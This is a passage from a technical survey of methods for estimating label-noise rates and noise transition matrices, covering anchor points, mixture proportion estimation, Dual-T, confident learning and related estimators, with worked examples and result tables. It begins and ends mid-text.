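Suppose the true noise rate is 0.2. In the first round the guess is 0.25 and the margin is 0.125, so the procedure accepts the guess only if the lowest disagreement is below 0.125. The lowest disagreement will typically be about 0.2, so the procedure rejects the guess. A bound of 0.25 would have been safe, but with a margin of 0.125, an observed 0.2 could also come from a true rate of 0.3. In the second round the guess is 0.375 and the margin is 0.0625, which gives a threshold of 0.3125. The lowest disagreement is again about 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the procedure returns 0.375. With 1,000 classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, the two rounds need about 360 and 1,530 examples.

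The result is a bound, and here it is 0.375, almost twice the true rate of 0.2. Using it in place of the true rate in Angluin and Laird's formula makes the required number of training examples 5.8 times as large. Diochnos proves that this factor can't exceed 16 when the procedure succeeds. Step 2 is a more serious difficulty, because finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-hard even for simple rules that label an example positive when it has every feature on some list.

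### Assuming irreducible classes

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, allow the classes to overlap and the flip rates to differ. They treat the examples with a given label as a mixture of two populations. Let $F$ be the distribution of features among examples with the label "positive", $H$ the distribution among those with the label "negative", and $G$ the distribution among true positives. If the noise is class-conditional and the labels are right often enough, then

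$$F = (1-\kappa)G + \kappa H$$

for some share $\kappa$. The dataset contains samples from $F$ and $H$, but not from $G$. Estimating $\kappa$ from such samples is called mixture proportion estimation.

Without knowing $G$, we can't tell how much of $H$ to subtract from $F$. In the two-group example, 80% of the examples labelled "positive" are in the first group, compared with 20% of those labelled "negative". If $\kappa$ is zero, the true positives are distributed like $F$. If $\kappa$ is 1/9, 87.5% of them are in the first group, and if it is 1/4, all of them are. $\kappa$ can't be larger than 1/4, because the second group would then have fewer than zero true positives.

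Irreducibility is the assumption that $G$ is not a mixture of $H$ and some other distribution. Under this assumption, $\kappa$ takes its largest possible value, the lowest ratio of $F$ to $H$ anywhere in the data. In the example, this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

This is not yet the noise rate. Swapping the two labels gives a second share, $\kappa'$, and the inverse flip rate for the label "positive" is

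$$\frac{\kappa(1-\kappa')}{1-\kappa\kappa'}.$$

With both shares at 1/4, it is 20%. The same holds for the label "negative", so the noise rate is 20% as well.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that any two different distributions $F$ and $H$ have exactly one solution in which the true classes are irreducible (neither contains a share of the other) and the inverse flip rates add up to less than one. This solution also has the largest possible sum of inverse flip rates. They argue that it is the natural choice because it is the only one produced by a rule that works for all distributions, treats both classes alike, responds smoothly to changes in the noise, and recovers the same classes after a little noise is added to them. This argument supports a convention for cases in which nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that real classes are irreducible. They acknowledge that someone who knows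 the form of the classes may reach a different solution.

Classes can be irreducible even if they overlap everywhere. This is true of two bell curves with equal widths and different centres, because each class becomes vastly more common than the other far enough out on its own side. If one curve is wider, the assumption fails, because the wider class is more common in both tails. How badly it fails depends on how far apart the centres are. Suppose the wider curve has twice the standard deviation of the narrower one. It can then be written as a mixture in which the narrower curve has a weight of up to 26% if the centres are two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart, but less than 1% if they are five apart.

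Some applications violate the irreducibility assumption more thoroughly. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives the example of a company that wants to know what share of a population will buy its product. The company has data on past buyers ($H$) and on the whole population ($F$), but no customer's recorded features make a purchase certain. Methods that assume irreducibility then overestimate the share, even with unlimited data.

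Zhu and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely knowing the highest probability of a purchase within some part of the population. Suppose that the type of customer most over-represented among buyers makes up 25% of buyers and 10% of the population. Under irreducibility, everyone of this type buys, so buyers must be 10 / 25 = 40% of the population. If the company knows that only half of them buy, the correct share is 0.5 × 40% = 20%. Even a rough limit, such as knowing that at most 70% of them buy, would reduce the estimate to 28%, and a valid limit can never make the estimate worse in the long run. This knowledge has to come from outside the noisy data, for instance from an expert who can label one type of example reliably.

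### Assuming anchor points

An anchor point is an example that belongs to one class with certainty. Under class-conditional noise, its noisy class posterior is the row of the transition matrix for that class. If a photograph certainly shows a dog and photographs like it get the label "dog" 90% of the time, the flip rate for dogs is 10%. One anchor point per class gives the whole matrix. If no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others, the matrix and the noisy label counts determine the true class shares, and so the overall noise rate.

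Assuming that anchor points exist is stronger than assuming irreducibility. The two bell curves of equal width are irreducible but have no anchor points, because the probability of a class approaches 100% in the tails without reaching it. The anchor-point assumption rules out any class whose members could all belong to another class, judging by their features.

Using a point that is almost an anchor point causes a moderate error. Suppose the flip rates are 10% for dogs and 40% for cats, and the clearest photograph of a dog still has a 5% chance of showing a cat. Such photographs get the label "dog" 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5% of the time. Treating one as an anchor point gives a flip rate of 12.5% for dogs instead of 10%. As with the other assumptions of certainty, the remaining ambiguity gets counted as label noise.

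### Using three labels per example

Extra labels can replace the assumption of certainty. If three annotators label each example and their errors are independent given the true class, their error rates can be worked out from the pattern of agreement. Liu and colleagues prove that three such labels are enough and that fewer are not. They require the labels to be informative, meaning that no row of the transition matrix is a linear combination of the others. With two classes, this only means that the flip rates do not add up to one.

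The proof that three labels are enough uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. The theorem covers a hidden variable with $K$ possible values and three observed variables that are independent given the hidden one. Here the hidden variable is the true class and the observed variables are the labels. Each observed variable has a matrix of probabilities with one row per hidden value. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ of its rows are linearly independent. The three matrices are identifiable, up to renaming the classes, if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least $2K+2$. An informative label's matrix has Kruskal rank $K$, so the sum is $3K$, which is large enough when there are at least two classes.

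Two labels per example are too few to work out the noise rate. With two classes, the three unknowns are the share of examples that are truly positive and the two flip rates. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, sets out the proof in these terms. Two labels give the probability that the first is positive, the probability that the second is positive, and the probability that both are. If the annotators have the same flip rates, the first two probabilities are equal, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. A third label adds the missing equation.

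| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50% | 80% |
| Flip rate of positives | 10% | 20% |
| Flip rate of negatives | 50% | 30% |
| **Noise rate** | **30%** | **22%** |
| First label positive | 70% | 70% |
| First two labels positive | 53% | 53% |
| All three labels positive | 42.7% | 41.5% |

Distinguishing these scenarios requires at least three labels per example, however many examples there are. Even with three, the differences are small enough that it would take hundreds of examples.

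Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, object that the requirement for informative labels becomes harder to satisfy as the number of classes grows, and that it is unclear what an annotator must do to meet it. They find that, without this requirement, $2C-1$ labels per example are necessary and sufficient for $C$ classes. This is still three labels for two classes, but 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand.

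Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a blurred photograph can mislead all three annotators at once. Suppose two classes are equally common, and annotators never err on half of the photographs but err 40% of the time on the other half. The noise rate is 20%, and two annotators agree on 76% of the photographs. Independent annotators with an error rate of about 14% would agree equally often, so someone who assumes independence will underestimate the noise rate as 14%. Ambiguity has the opposite effect on estimates that assume anchor points, making the noise rate look too high.

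A similar limit applies when each image has several tags, such as "sea", "blue" and "dolphin", and noisy tags for related classes are used instead of repeated labels. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves that two noisy tags are not enough to determine the flip rates for one of them. Three are enough if the other two are independent given the true value of the tag whose flip rates are being estimated, but not if they remain related.

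### Why instance-dependent noise is harder

Under instance-dependent noise, each example $x$ has its own matrix $T(x)$. With ten classes, this matrix contains 90 unknowns and the clean class probabilities add nine more, but the noisy class posterior gives only nine equations. Under class-conditional noise, other examples would give further equations for the same matrix, but here each new example adds a new matrix.

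In a two-class illustration from Liu and colleagues, an example gets the label "positive" 70% of the time. It could be positive with certainty and have a flip rate of 30%, or it could be positive with a probability of 70%, with flip rates of 10% for positives and 23.3% for negatives. Even a known anchor point does not help much, because it reveals only one row of its own matrix and nothing about other examples' matrices.

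Researchers get round this by assuming that the matrices of different examples are related. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar examples have similar matrices, since people tend to make the same mistakes on things that look alike. Its method penalises differences between the matrices of neighbouring examples during training. The assumption fails if, for example, one annotator labels all the pictures up to a certain file number, a less careful one labels the rest, and similar pictures fall in both groups.

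Smoothness alone cannot leave only one solution, even with unlimited data, although Cheng and colleagues expect it to. A matrix that is the same for every example is perfectly smooth, and in the two-group example such matrices are consistent with any noise rate from 0% to 20%. The missing information has to come from another step in their method, which selects examples whose labels are probably correct and learns the matrices from those.

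Another approach is to divide the examples into groups that share a matrix, for instance by the age or gender of the people in the photographs. Features can then serve as extra labels. Liu and colleagues prove that one noisy label per example is enough if the groups are known and there are at least as many informative features as classes. The proof also makes the demanding assumption that the features are independent of each other given the true class. If the groups are unknown, it requires $2gK-1$ such features for $g$ groups and $K$ classes, or 99 for five groups and ten classes. The labels of an example's nearest neighbours can similarly serve as its second and third labels, if the neighbours share its true class and its matrix.

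Causal assumptions can reduce the number of distinct matrices. A photograph contains far more detail than an annotator's mistakes are likely to depend on. Yao and colleagues (2021) use assumptions about how images and labels arise to look for a compact description of each example that contains everything relevant to the errors. Examples with the same description then share a matrix. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes identification easier only if there are few different descriptions. If the description leaves out something that affects the errors, the method will treat examples with different matrices as if they had the same one.

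### Which assumptions can be checked?

Irreducibility and anchor points are the hardest to check. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that both concern the true classes, which the dataset does not show separately. One can work out from the data the largest share of $H$ that could be removed from $F$, but not whether that is the right share. Anchor points also require that a class never occurs in some region, which no finite sample can establish.

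Kanamori and colleagues propose an assumption that is easier to test. Suppose weight and ear length are unrelated among dogs, and also among cats. In a mixture of dogs and cats the two features will usually be related, because the species differ in both. The method combines the distributions of examples labelled "dog" and "cat", giving one of them a negative weight, until the relation disappears. Under some further conditions, the result is the distribution of a single true class. One can then check on fresh data whether the two features are unrelated in the result. If they are related, the solution is wrong, but passing this test does not prove that the features are unrelated within the true class.

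Tests can show that the assumption of a perfect classifier is wrong, but they can't fully confirm it. If the best classifier in a richer set disagrees less with fresh noisy labels than the best in the original set, the original set did not contain a perfect one. With symmetric noise, a perfect classifier must also disagree with the labels equally often on the examples it calls dogs and on those it calls cats. If the rates are 10% and 40%, the noise is not symmetric, the classifier is not perfect, or both. Equal rates could still be due to ambiguity, as in the two-group example.

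The number of labels per example and the number of classes determine whether repeated labels can be used to check that annotators' errors are independent. With two classes and three interchangeable labels, there are three unknowns and three independent frequencies, so a solution will often fit perfectly even if the annotators share their mistakes. A fourth label adds a frequency that the solution must also match, without adding an unknown. With ten classes, three labels already give 219 independent frequencies for 99 unknowns, so dependent errors can cause a poor fit in many more ways.

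## How do estimators use a classifier's predicted probabilities?

A classifier trained on a noisy dataset gives every example a probability for each label. With enough data and a suitable model, these probabilities approach the noisy class posterior, and estimators can then use the assumptions in the previous section to convert them into flip rates. In practice the probabilities are less accurate, and neural networks in particular tend to be overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

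The estimators in this section all assume class-conditional noise, but they depend on exact probabilities to different degrees. Some take a flip rate directly from a single predicted probability, while others use only how the probabilities rank the examples.

### Mixture proportion estimation

With two classes, the examples that share a label are a mixture of the two true classes. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, 16% of those labelled "dog" and 72% of those labelled "cat" are cats. Subtracting a share $\kappa$ = 0.16 / 0.72 = 2/9 of the "cat"-labelled distribution from the "dog"-labelled distribution removes all the cats from the latter. Removing all the dogs from the "cat"-labelled distribution requires subtracting a share $\kappa'$ = 0.28 / 0.84 = 1/3 of the "dog"-labelled distribution.

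The formula in the previous section converts these two shares into inverse flip rates of 16% for "dog" and 28% for "cat". Since 75% of the labels are "dog", the noise rate is 0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 19%. Solving two mixture problems is therefore enough to estimate the noise rate.

Under irreducibility, $\kappa$ is the lowest ratio, across all regions of the data, of the share of all "dog" labels that fall in a region to the share of all "cat" labels that fall there. In a sample, small regions can have low ratios by chance. Suppose equal numbers of photographs are labelled "dog" and "cat", and a region would contain on average ten labelled "cat" and 2.5 labelled "dog". About 8% of the time it will contain none labelled "dog", which gives a ratio of zero instead of 1/4. A search for the lowest ratio among thousands of regions will almost certainly find one that is low by chance, which makes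 the estimated noise rate too low.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) describes how a 2010 method by Blanchard and colleagues dealt with this by adding a margin of error to both shares before dividing them. The method's estimate converges to the right value, but possibly very slowly, and its search over regions takes too much computation to carry out.

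In 2015 Clayton Scott proved a faster rate under the stronger assumption that some region of a certain minimum size contains examples from $H$ but none from the class to be recovered. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample. Scott also showed that searching simple regions such as balls is enough, but the number of steps still grows as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of features. With 1,000 examples and ten features, the search would take on the order of $10^{30}$ steps.

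In practice, researchers replace the search with a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are the same size and a photograph has an 80% chance of coming from the "cat" sample, the ratio at that point is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Scott's practical version gets the lowest ratio from the classifier's ROC curve, which shows what share of each sample scores above each possible cut-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that this gives the right answer when the classifier's probabilities are exact, but the effect of errors in them is not well understood. They also find it too roundabout to estimate a probability for every example to get a single number.

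Their own method needs no classifier. It uses a kernel function to define many numerical features of each example, and represents each distribution by the averages of those features. For each candidate $\kappa$, it subtracts that share of $H$ from $F$ and measures how far the result is from the nearest genuine distribution. If $\kappa$ is too large, some region gets a negative probability, as happens above 1/4 in the two-group example of the previous section.

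With unlimited data, the distance is zero up to the right value and positive beyond it. In a finite sample it starts to rise slightly earlier, so the method uses the point where the rise becomes steep. The threshold for steepness is a matter of judgement, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two settings. They built mixtures with known proportions from six standard datasets, using samples of 400 to 3,200 examples. Their method matched or beat three others on every dataset except the mushroom dataset.

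The main drawback of mixture methods is that most handle only two classes. Xabier de Juan and colleagues add, in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, that others rely on algorithms too slow to run.

### Reading flip rates from anchor points

The anchor-point estimator works with any number of classes. Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao proposed it for two classes in 2016, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to more in 2017. It has three steps:

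1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels, so that its outputs estimate the noisy class posterior.
2. For each class, find the example with the highest predicted probability of that label, and treat it as an anchor point.
3. Use the predicted probabilities for that example as the class's row of the transition matrix.

Suppose the photograph that scores highest for "dog" gets 80% for "dog", 15% for "fox" and 5% for "cow". These three numbers become the matrix's row for dogs, so the estimated flip rate for dogs is 20%. The estimator then calculates the noise rate from the complete matrix and the label counts.

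The second step finds a true anchor point if one exists, if the probabilities are exact, and if photographs of dogs are labelled "dog" more often than photographs of any other class. A photograph that might show another animal is then less likely to be labelled "dog" than one that certainly shows a dog.

The estimate is sensitive to errors in a few extreme outputs. If the true probability is 80% but the network outputs 97%, the estimated flip rate is 3% instead of 20%. Choosing the highest output makes such an underestimate more likely, even if the network is right on average. Suppose 5,000 photographs all have a true probability of 80%, and the network's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest output will typically be about 91%, which gives an estimated flip rate of 9%.

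For some datasets, Patrini and colleagues therefore used the example at the 97th percentile of the scores instead of the highest. *Dual T* (2020) points out that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge. The right percentile also depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, the top 3% of scores for "dog" should all belong to dogs. With 100, only 1% of the photographs show dogs, so the one at the 97th percentile would probably show another animal.

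Noisy labels also make overconfidence worse. With clean labels, probabilities close to 100% are often correct, so overconfidence does less harm. But if every class has a flip rate of 20%, no example has more than an 80% chance of any label, and an ordinary network has no such limit built in. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) demonstrate this in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, where the outputs of a small network trained on artificial data in three classes often exceeded the limits set by the true noise transition matrix.

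They also measured how much this affects the estimated matrix. For each true class, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated rows. They then averaged these values over the classes to get the matrix error, in percentage points. An estimate that assumes no noise has a matrix error equal to the average flip rate.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the anchor-point estimator had a matrix error of 47.6 points. An estimated flip rate of about 2% would produce this error, so the estimator missed nearly all the noise. Without injected noise, its error was zero to two decimal places, but a method that always estimates zero noise would do equally well on that test.

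### Revising the matrix during training

T-Revision, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) introduced, starts from the anchor-point estimate $\hat{T}$ and adds a matrix of adjustments $\Delta T$. Training then improves the classifier and the adjustments together. The network outputs clean probabilities, and $\hat{T} + \Delta T$ converts them into probabilities of noisy labels. The weight of each example in the loss is

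$$\frac{\text{predicted clean probability of its label}}{\text{predicted noisy probability of its label}}.$$

With flip rates of 10% for dogs and 40% for cats, a photograph that certainly shows a dog gets a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 if its label is "dog" and zero if its label is "cat". If the matrix is right, the weighted loss on noisy data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean data. The user stops training when the model best predicts the labels in a held-out part of the noisy data, so the method needs no clean labels.

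The adjustments are based on the idea that a good matrix should lead to a low loss on clean data, but no theorem shows that training will find the true matrix. The published experiments also did not force the adjusted matrix to be valid, so its rows may not add up to one, which makes it harder to read a noise rate from it.

The method was tested without anchor points by removing the 20% of CIFAR-100 images in each class with the highest estimated class probabilities. At 50% symmetric noise, this reduced the accuracy of the weighted method without adjustments from 43.97% to 39.28%. With the adjustments, accuracy was 44.75%. But accuracy can improve without the matrix improving much. In Zhang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, T-Revision reduced the matrix error only from 47.6 to 43.1 points.

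### Combining probabilities with counts

The Dual-T estimator corrects the probabilities by counting labels. It uses the class that the network predicts as a stepping stone between the true class and the noisy label:

$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \sum_l P(\text{predicted } l \mid \text{true } i) \; P(\text{labelled } j \mid \text{predicted } l).$$

The first factor comes from the network's probabilities at the anchor points, as before. For the second, the estimator takes all the examples for which the network's most likely label is $l$ and counts how many have each noisy label.

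Suppose two classes, dogs and cats, both have a flip rate of 20%, and the network outputs 97% and 3% at the anchor points. Suppose 80% of the photographs it predicts to be dogs have the label "dog", and likewise for cats. The estimated chance of a correct label is then 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 78.2%. This implies a flip rate of 21.8%, which is much closer to the true 20% than the 3% implied by the network's outputs alone.

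Dual-T assumes that once we know the network's prediction, the true class gives no further information about the noisy label. This can fail if the network is not overconfident. If the network gave the exact probabilities of 80% and 20% at the anchor points, the same calculation would return 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, a flip rate of 32% instead of 20%, because it would in effect apply the noise twice. Dual-T therefore corrects for overconfidence, and making the network's probabilities more accurate beforehand could make the estimate worse.

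*Dual T* had a lower matrix error than the anchor-point estimator in its experiments on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its error was lower with large samples but sometimes higher with small ones, which had too few images per class for reliable counts.

Dual-T's better estimates could greatly improve the accuracy of methods that need a noise rate. When Co-teaching used flip rates from Dual-T instead of the anchor-point estimator, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise rose from 39.71% to 71.49%. On Fashion-MNIST with the same noise, however, its accuracy fell from 83.43% to 77.45%.

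### Fitting a triangle around the data

Two methods from 2021 train a classifier for the true classes and a transition matrix at the same time, so that the two combined predict the noisy labels. This avoids estimating the noisy class posterior separately. Many pairs of classifier and matrix fit equally well, so each method needs a rule for choosing one.

The choice is easiest to see with two classes. If the flip rates are 10% for dogs and 40% for cats, every photograph's chance of being labelled "dog" is between 40% and 90%. The lower end of this range is the flip rate for cats, and 100% minus the upper end is the flip rate for dogs. A wider range, such as 30% to 95%, would also contain every photograph's chance. The widest range, 0% to 100%, corresponds to no noise.

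With three classes, each example's class probabilities place it at a point in a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty about the label. The three rows of the transition matrix are the corners of a smaller triangle inside it. Every example lies within this smaller triangle, and anchor points lie at its corners. With more classes, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in more dimensions. Estimating the matrix means finding the corners of the smaller simplex from the points inside it.

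Zhang and colleagues choose the solution in which the predicted clean probabilities differ most between examples. They measure the difference between two examples by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. An example that is certainly a dog and one that is certainly a cat are at a distance of 1. The noise in this illustration reduces the distance between their label probabilities to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Noise can only shrink these distances, so looking for the largest distances undoes it as far as possible. During training, the method subtracts from the loss 0.1 times the average distance between random pairs of examples.

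Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimated matrix converges to the true one if the dataset contains anchor points for every class, and the method doesn't need to identify them. They tested two ways of updating the matrix. One uses gradient descent. The other keeps a running table of predicted classes against given labels, gradually reduces the weight of older counts, and samples the matrix from a distribution based on the table.

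*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) chooses the smallest simplex that contains the data. The method adds a small multiple of $\log \det \hat{T}$ to the loss, where $\det \hat{T}$ measures the simplex's volume. With two classes, the determinant is one minus the sum of the two flip rates. In the example it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5, the length of the stretch from 40% to 90%.

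This rule can work without anchor points when there are at least three classes. Li and colleagues require the clean class probabilities to be "sufficiently scattered". With three classes, the region spanned by the examples' clean probabilities must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible probabilities, and a further condition rules out rotated triangles. The circle touches all three sides, so some examples must lie on each side. This means each class needs examples that certainly do not belong to it, such as an animal that could be a dog or a fox but is clearly not a cow. This is easier to satisfy than requiring every class to have examples that certainly belong to it. But with two classes, ruling out one means being certain of the other, so the method still needs anchor points.

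The table shows the matrix errors, in percentage points, that Zhang and colleagues measured for five estimators.

| | MNIST, 50% symmetric | MNIST, 40% pair | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% pair | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no noise | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Anchor points | 34.1 | 39.7 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| T-Revision | 32.9 | 39.9 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
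| Dual-T | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 33.3 |
| Total variation, gradient | 1.5 | 39.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 37.8 |
| Total variation, table | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 |

The newer methods are usually far better, but none is reliable everywhere. The gradient version had the lowest error in three of the six tests, yet it missed almost all the noise on MNIST and CIFAR-100 with pair noise. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, every method's estimate was more than 13 points from the true matrix.

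The results for symmetric noise also overstate how well the gradient version works, because it always started from a matrix with 50% on the diagonal and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, which equals the true matrix in those tests. It still reached the right answer from that start in some other cases, such as CIFAR-10 with pair noise.

The opposite error appears on data without injected noise, where the true matrix has no noise and the matrix error is therefore the average estimated flip rate. The table version's error was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.0 on CIFAR-100, so a user would have concluded that about 22% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The gradient version's estimates were 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100.

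Li and colleagues' method had a lower error than the anchor-point estimator, T-Revision and Dual-T in every setting they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, its error was about 0.25, compared with about 0.75 for the others. Their error measure is twice the one in the table, so these figures correspond to roughly 12 and 37 points, while assuming no noise would give an error of 45 points. Their method starts from a matrix with 50% on the diagonal, which is already the correct value for 50% symmetric noise, so the results for pair noise are better evidence. They expect further progress to depend mainly on better estimates of the noisy class posterior.

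### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, count examples instead of copying probabilities. Their method estimates how many examples have each combination of noisy label and true class. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and they released it as a free Python package called cleanlab. The steps are as follows:

1. Obtain predicted probabilities for each example from a model that was not trained on it. One way is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
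2. For each class, calculate a threshold, which is the average predicted probability of that label among the examples that have it.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its predicted probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples by given label and assigned class.
5. Scale up each row of this table so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The share of examples off the diagonal is the estimated noise rate.

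The thresholds compensate for a network that is more confident about one class than another. In the set of 1,000 photographs, an ideal network gives the label "dog" a 90% chance for clear pictures of dogs and a 40% chance for clear pictures of cats. The thresholds are 82% for "dog" and 46% for "cat". Every picture of a dog reaches only the "dog" threshold and every picture of a cat reaches only the "cat" threshold, so the counts match the true table and the estimated noise rate is 19%.

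If the network were overconfident and gave 99% and 20% instead of 90% and 40%, the thresholds would move to 86% and 58%. Every photograph would still go to its true class, so the result would be the same. The anchor-point estimator, however, would use these outputs as flip rates of 1% and 20% and give a noise rate of about 7%.

Thresholds can help even when most examples of a class have the wrong label. Suppose the labellers call 55% of the cats "dog". An ideal network would then predict "dog" as the most likely label for a cat. But the threshold for "cat" falls to 33%, and the network gives a clear picture of a cat a 45% chance of being labelled "cat", so the method still assigns it to the correct class.

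With real photographs, some examples reach no threshold. Suppose the method assigns 760 of the 1,000 photographs as follows.

| | Assigned to dog | Assigned to cat | Total assigned | All with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 500 | 100 | 600 | 750 |
| Labelled "cat" | 40 | 120 | 160 | 250 |

Scaling the first row up to 750 gives 625 and 125, and scaling the second up to 250 gives 62.5 and 187.5. The estimated number of wrong labels is 125 + 62.5 = 187.5, a noise rate of 18.75%. The scaling assumes that the photographs left out are mislabelled as often as the others with the same label. If blurred photographs are harder to assign and more often mislabelled, the estimate will be too low.

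Ambiguity has the opposite effect. In the two-group example, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have the label "positive", both thresholds are 68%. The method assigns all of the first group to the positive class and all of the second to the negative class, then counts every label that doesn't match as noise. It estimates a noise rate of 20%, even if all the labels are correct and each group just contains both classes. Estimators based on anchor points return the same upper limit.

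Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the counts can be exactly right even if the predicted probabilities contain errors. In their tests on CIFAR with injected noise, removing the suspected errors before training gave better results than seven other methods for learning from noisy labels. This comparison tests training performance rather than the accuracy of the estimated noise rate, and a classifier can benefit from cleaner data even if that estimate is somewhat wrong.

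### Counting labels in a carefully chosen group

The most recent of these estimators, by De Juan and colleagues, also counts labels, but only within a group of examples that very probably belong to the same class. This group replaces the single anchor point. They look for the examples among which a given noisy label is most common, then count all the labels in that group. If the group for "dog" has 2,000 photographs and 1,600 of them are labelled "dog", the estimated flip rate for dogs is 20%.

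To find the group, they split the data in half and train a classifier on the first half to distinguish examples labelled "dog" from all others. They rank the second half by the classifier's score and try every cut-off that keeps at least a set number of examples. They then choose the cut-off above which the largest share of examples are labelled "dog". The method uses only the ranking, so probabilities that are too high don't affect the result as long as their order is right.

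The minimum size prevents the search from picking a handful of examples that share a label by chance. As the group grows, the share labelled "dog" usually fluctuates at first, then levels off near the true value, and finally falls when other animals enter the group. De Juan and colleagues recommend making the group as large as possible before the share starts to fall.

A second version trains a separate classifier for each of several penalties for leaving an example out. When the penalty is low, the classifier accepts only the safest examples. This version does not need a complete ranking, but it requires many more classifiers.

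De Juan and colleagues describe their results as the first guarantees for transition-matrix estimates from a limited sample. Their first theorem covers a group of $m$ examples that someone has chosen without using the labels to be counted. For class $j$ and a total of $K$ classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry in the estimated row is within

$$\frac{2}{T_{jj} - \max_{l \neq j} T_{lj}} \left(R + \varepsilon\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

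of the true value. Here $R$ is the smallest share of other true classes that any group of the required size could contain. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one, in terms of its share of other noisy labels. The entry $T_{lj}$ is the chance that an example of another class $l$ gets the label $j$.

For example, suppose dogs get the right label 80% of the time, and no other class gets the label "dog" more than 10% of the time. Let the best group contain 2% other animals, and let the method find it, so that $\varepsilon$ is zero. With three classes, 2,000 examples in the group and 95% confidence, the two terms are

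$$\frac{2 \times 0.02}{0.8 - 0.1} \approx 0.057 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.064.$$

The estimate is therefore within about 12 percentage points of the truth. The first term is a bias, and more data will not remove it if every group of dogs contains some other animals. The second term shrinks as the group grows.

The actual error will usually be much smaller. A group with 2% other animals would have at least 0.98 × 0.8 = 78.4% "dog" labels, so the bias in the estimated flip rate is at most 1.6 points. The standard error from counting 2,000 labels is about 0.9 points.

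The bound becomes much weaker when classes are easy to confuse. With 45% pair noise, dogs get the right label 55% of the time, and another class gets the label "dog" 45% of the time. The first term rises from 0.057 to 2 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.40.

In practice, the method uses the same labels to choose the cut-off and to estimate the flip rate, so it needs a stronger theorem. For the version based on ranking, the second term is then about 3 if the second half of the data contains 30,000 examples and the group still has 2,000. A bound that large guarantees nothing, because the error of a probability can't exceed 1. The version with different costs has a smaller second term, about 0.084 with 20 costs, but its first term also depends on how well the classifiers solve their task, which is difficult to know on real data.

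The anchor-point estimator has a more basic problem, because it needs an accurate probability at a single point. In the worst case, the error of such an estimate shrinks only as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the probabilities vary. With 16 features and $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

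De Juan and colleagues tested how the error changes with the amount of data, using Letter (printed letters described by 16 features) with 50% symmetric noise and MNIST with 20% pair noise. On both, the anchor-point estimator's error levelled off, while the errors of the two new versions kept falling. They fell at a similar rate to the error of a reference method that started from the true matrix and used features from a network trained on other, clean data or labels.

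They also compared the methods on complete datasets. The table shows their results converted to the matrix error used above, in percentage points. The figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| Dataset and noise | Anchor points | New method, ranking | New method, costs |
|---|---|---|---|
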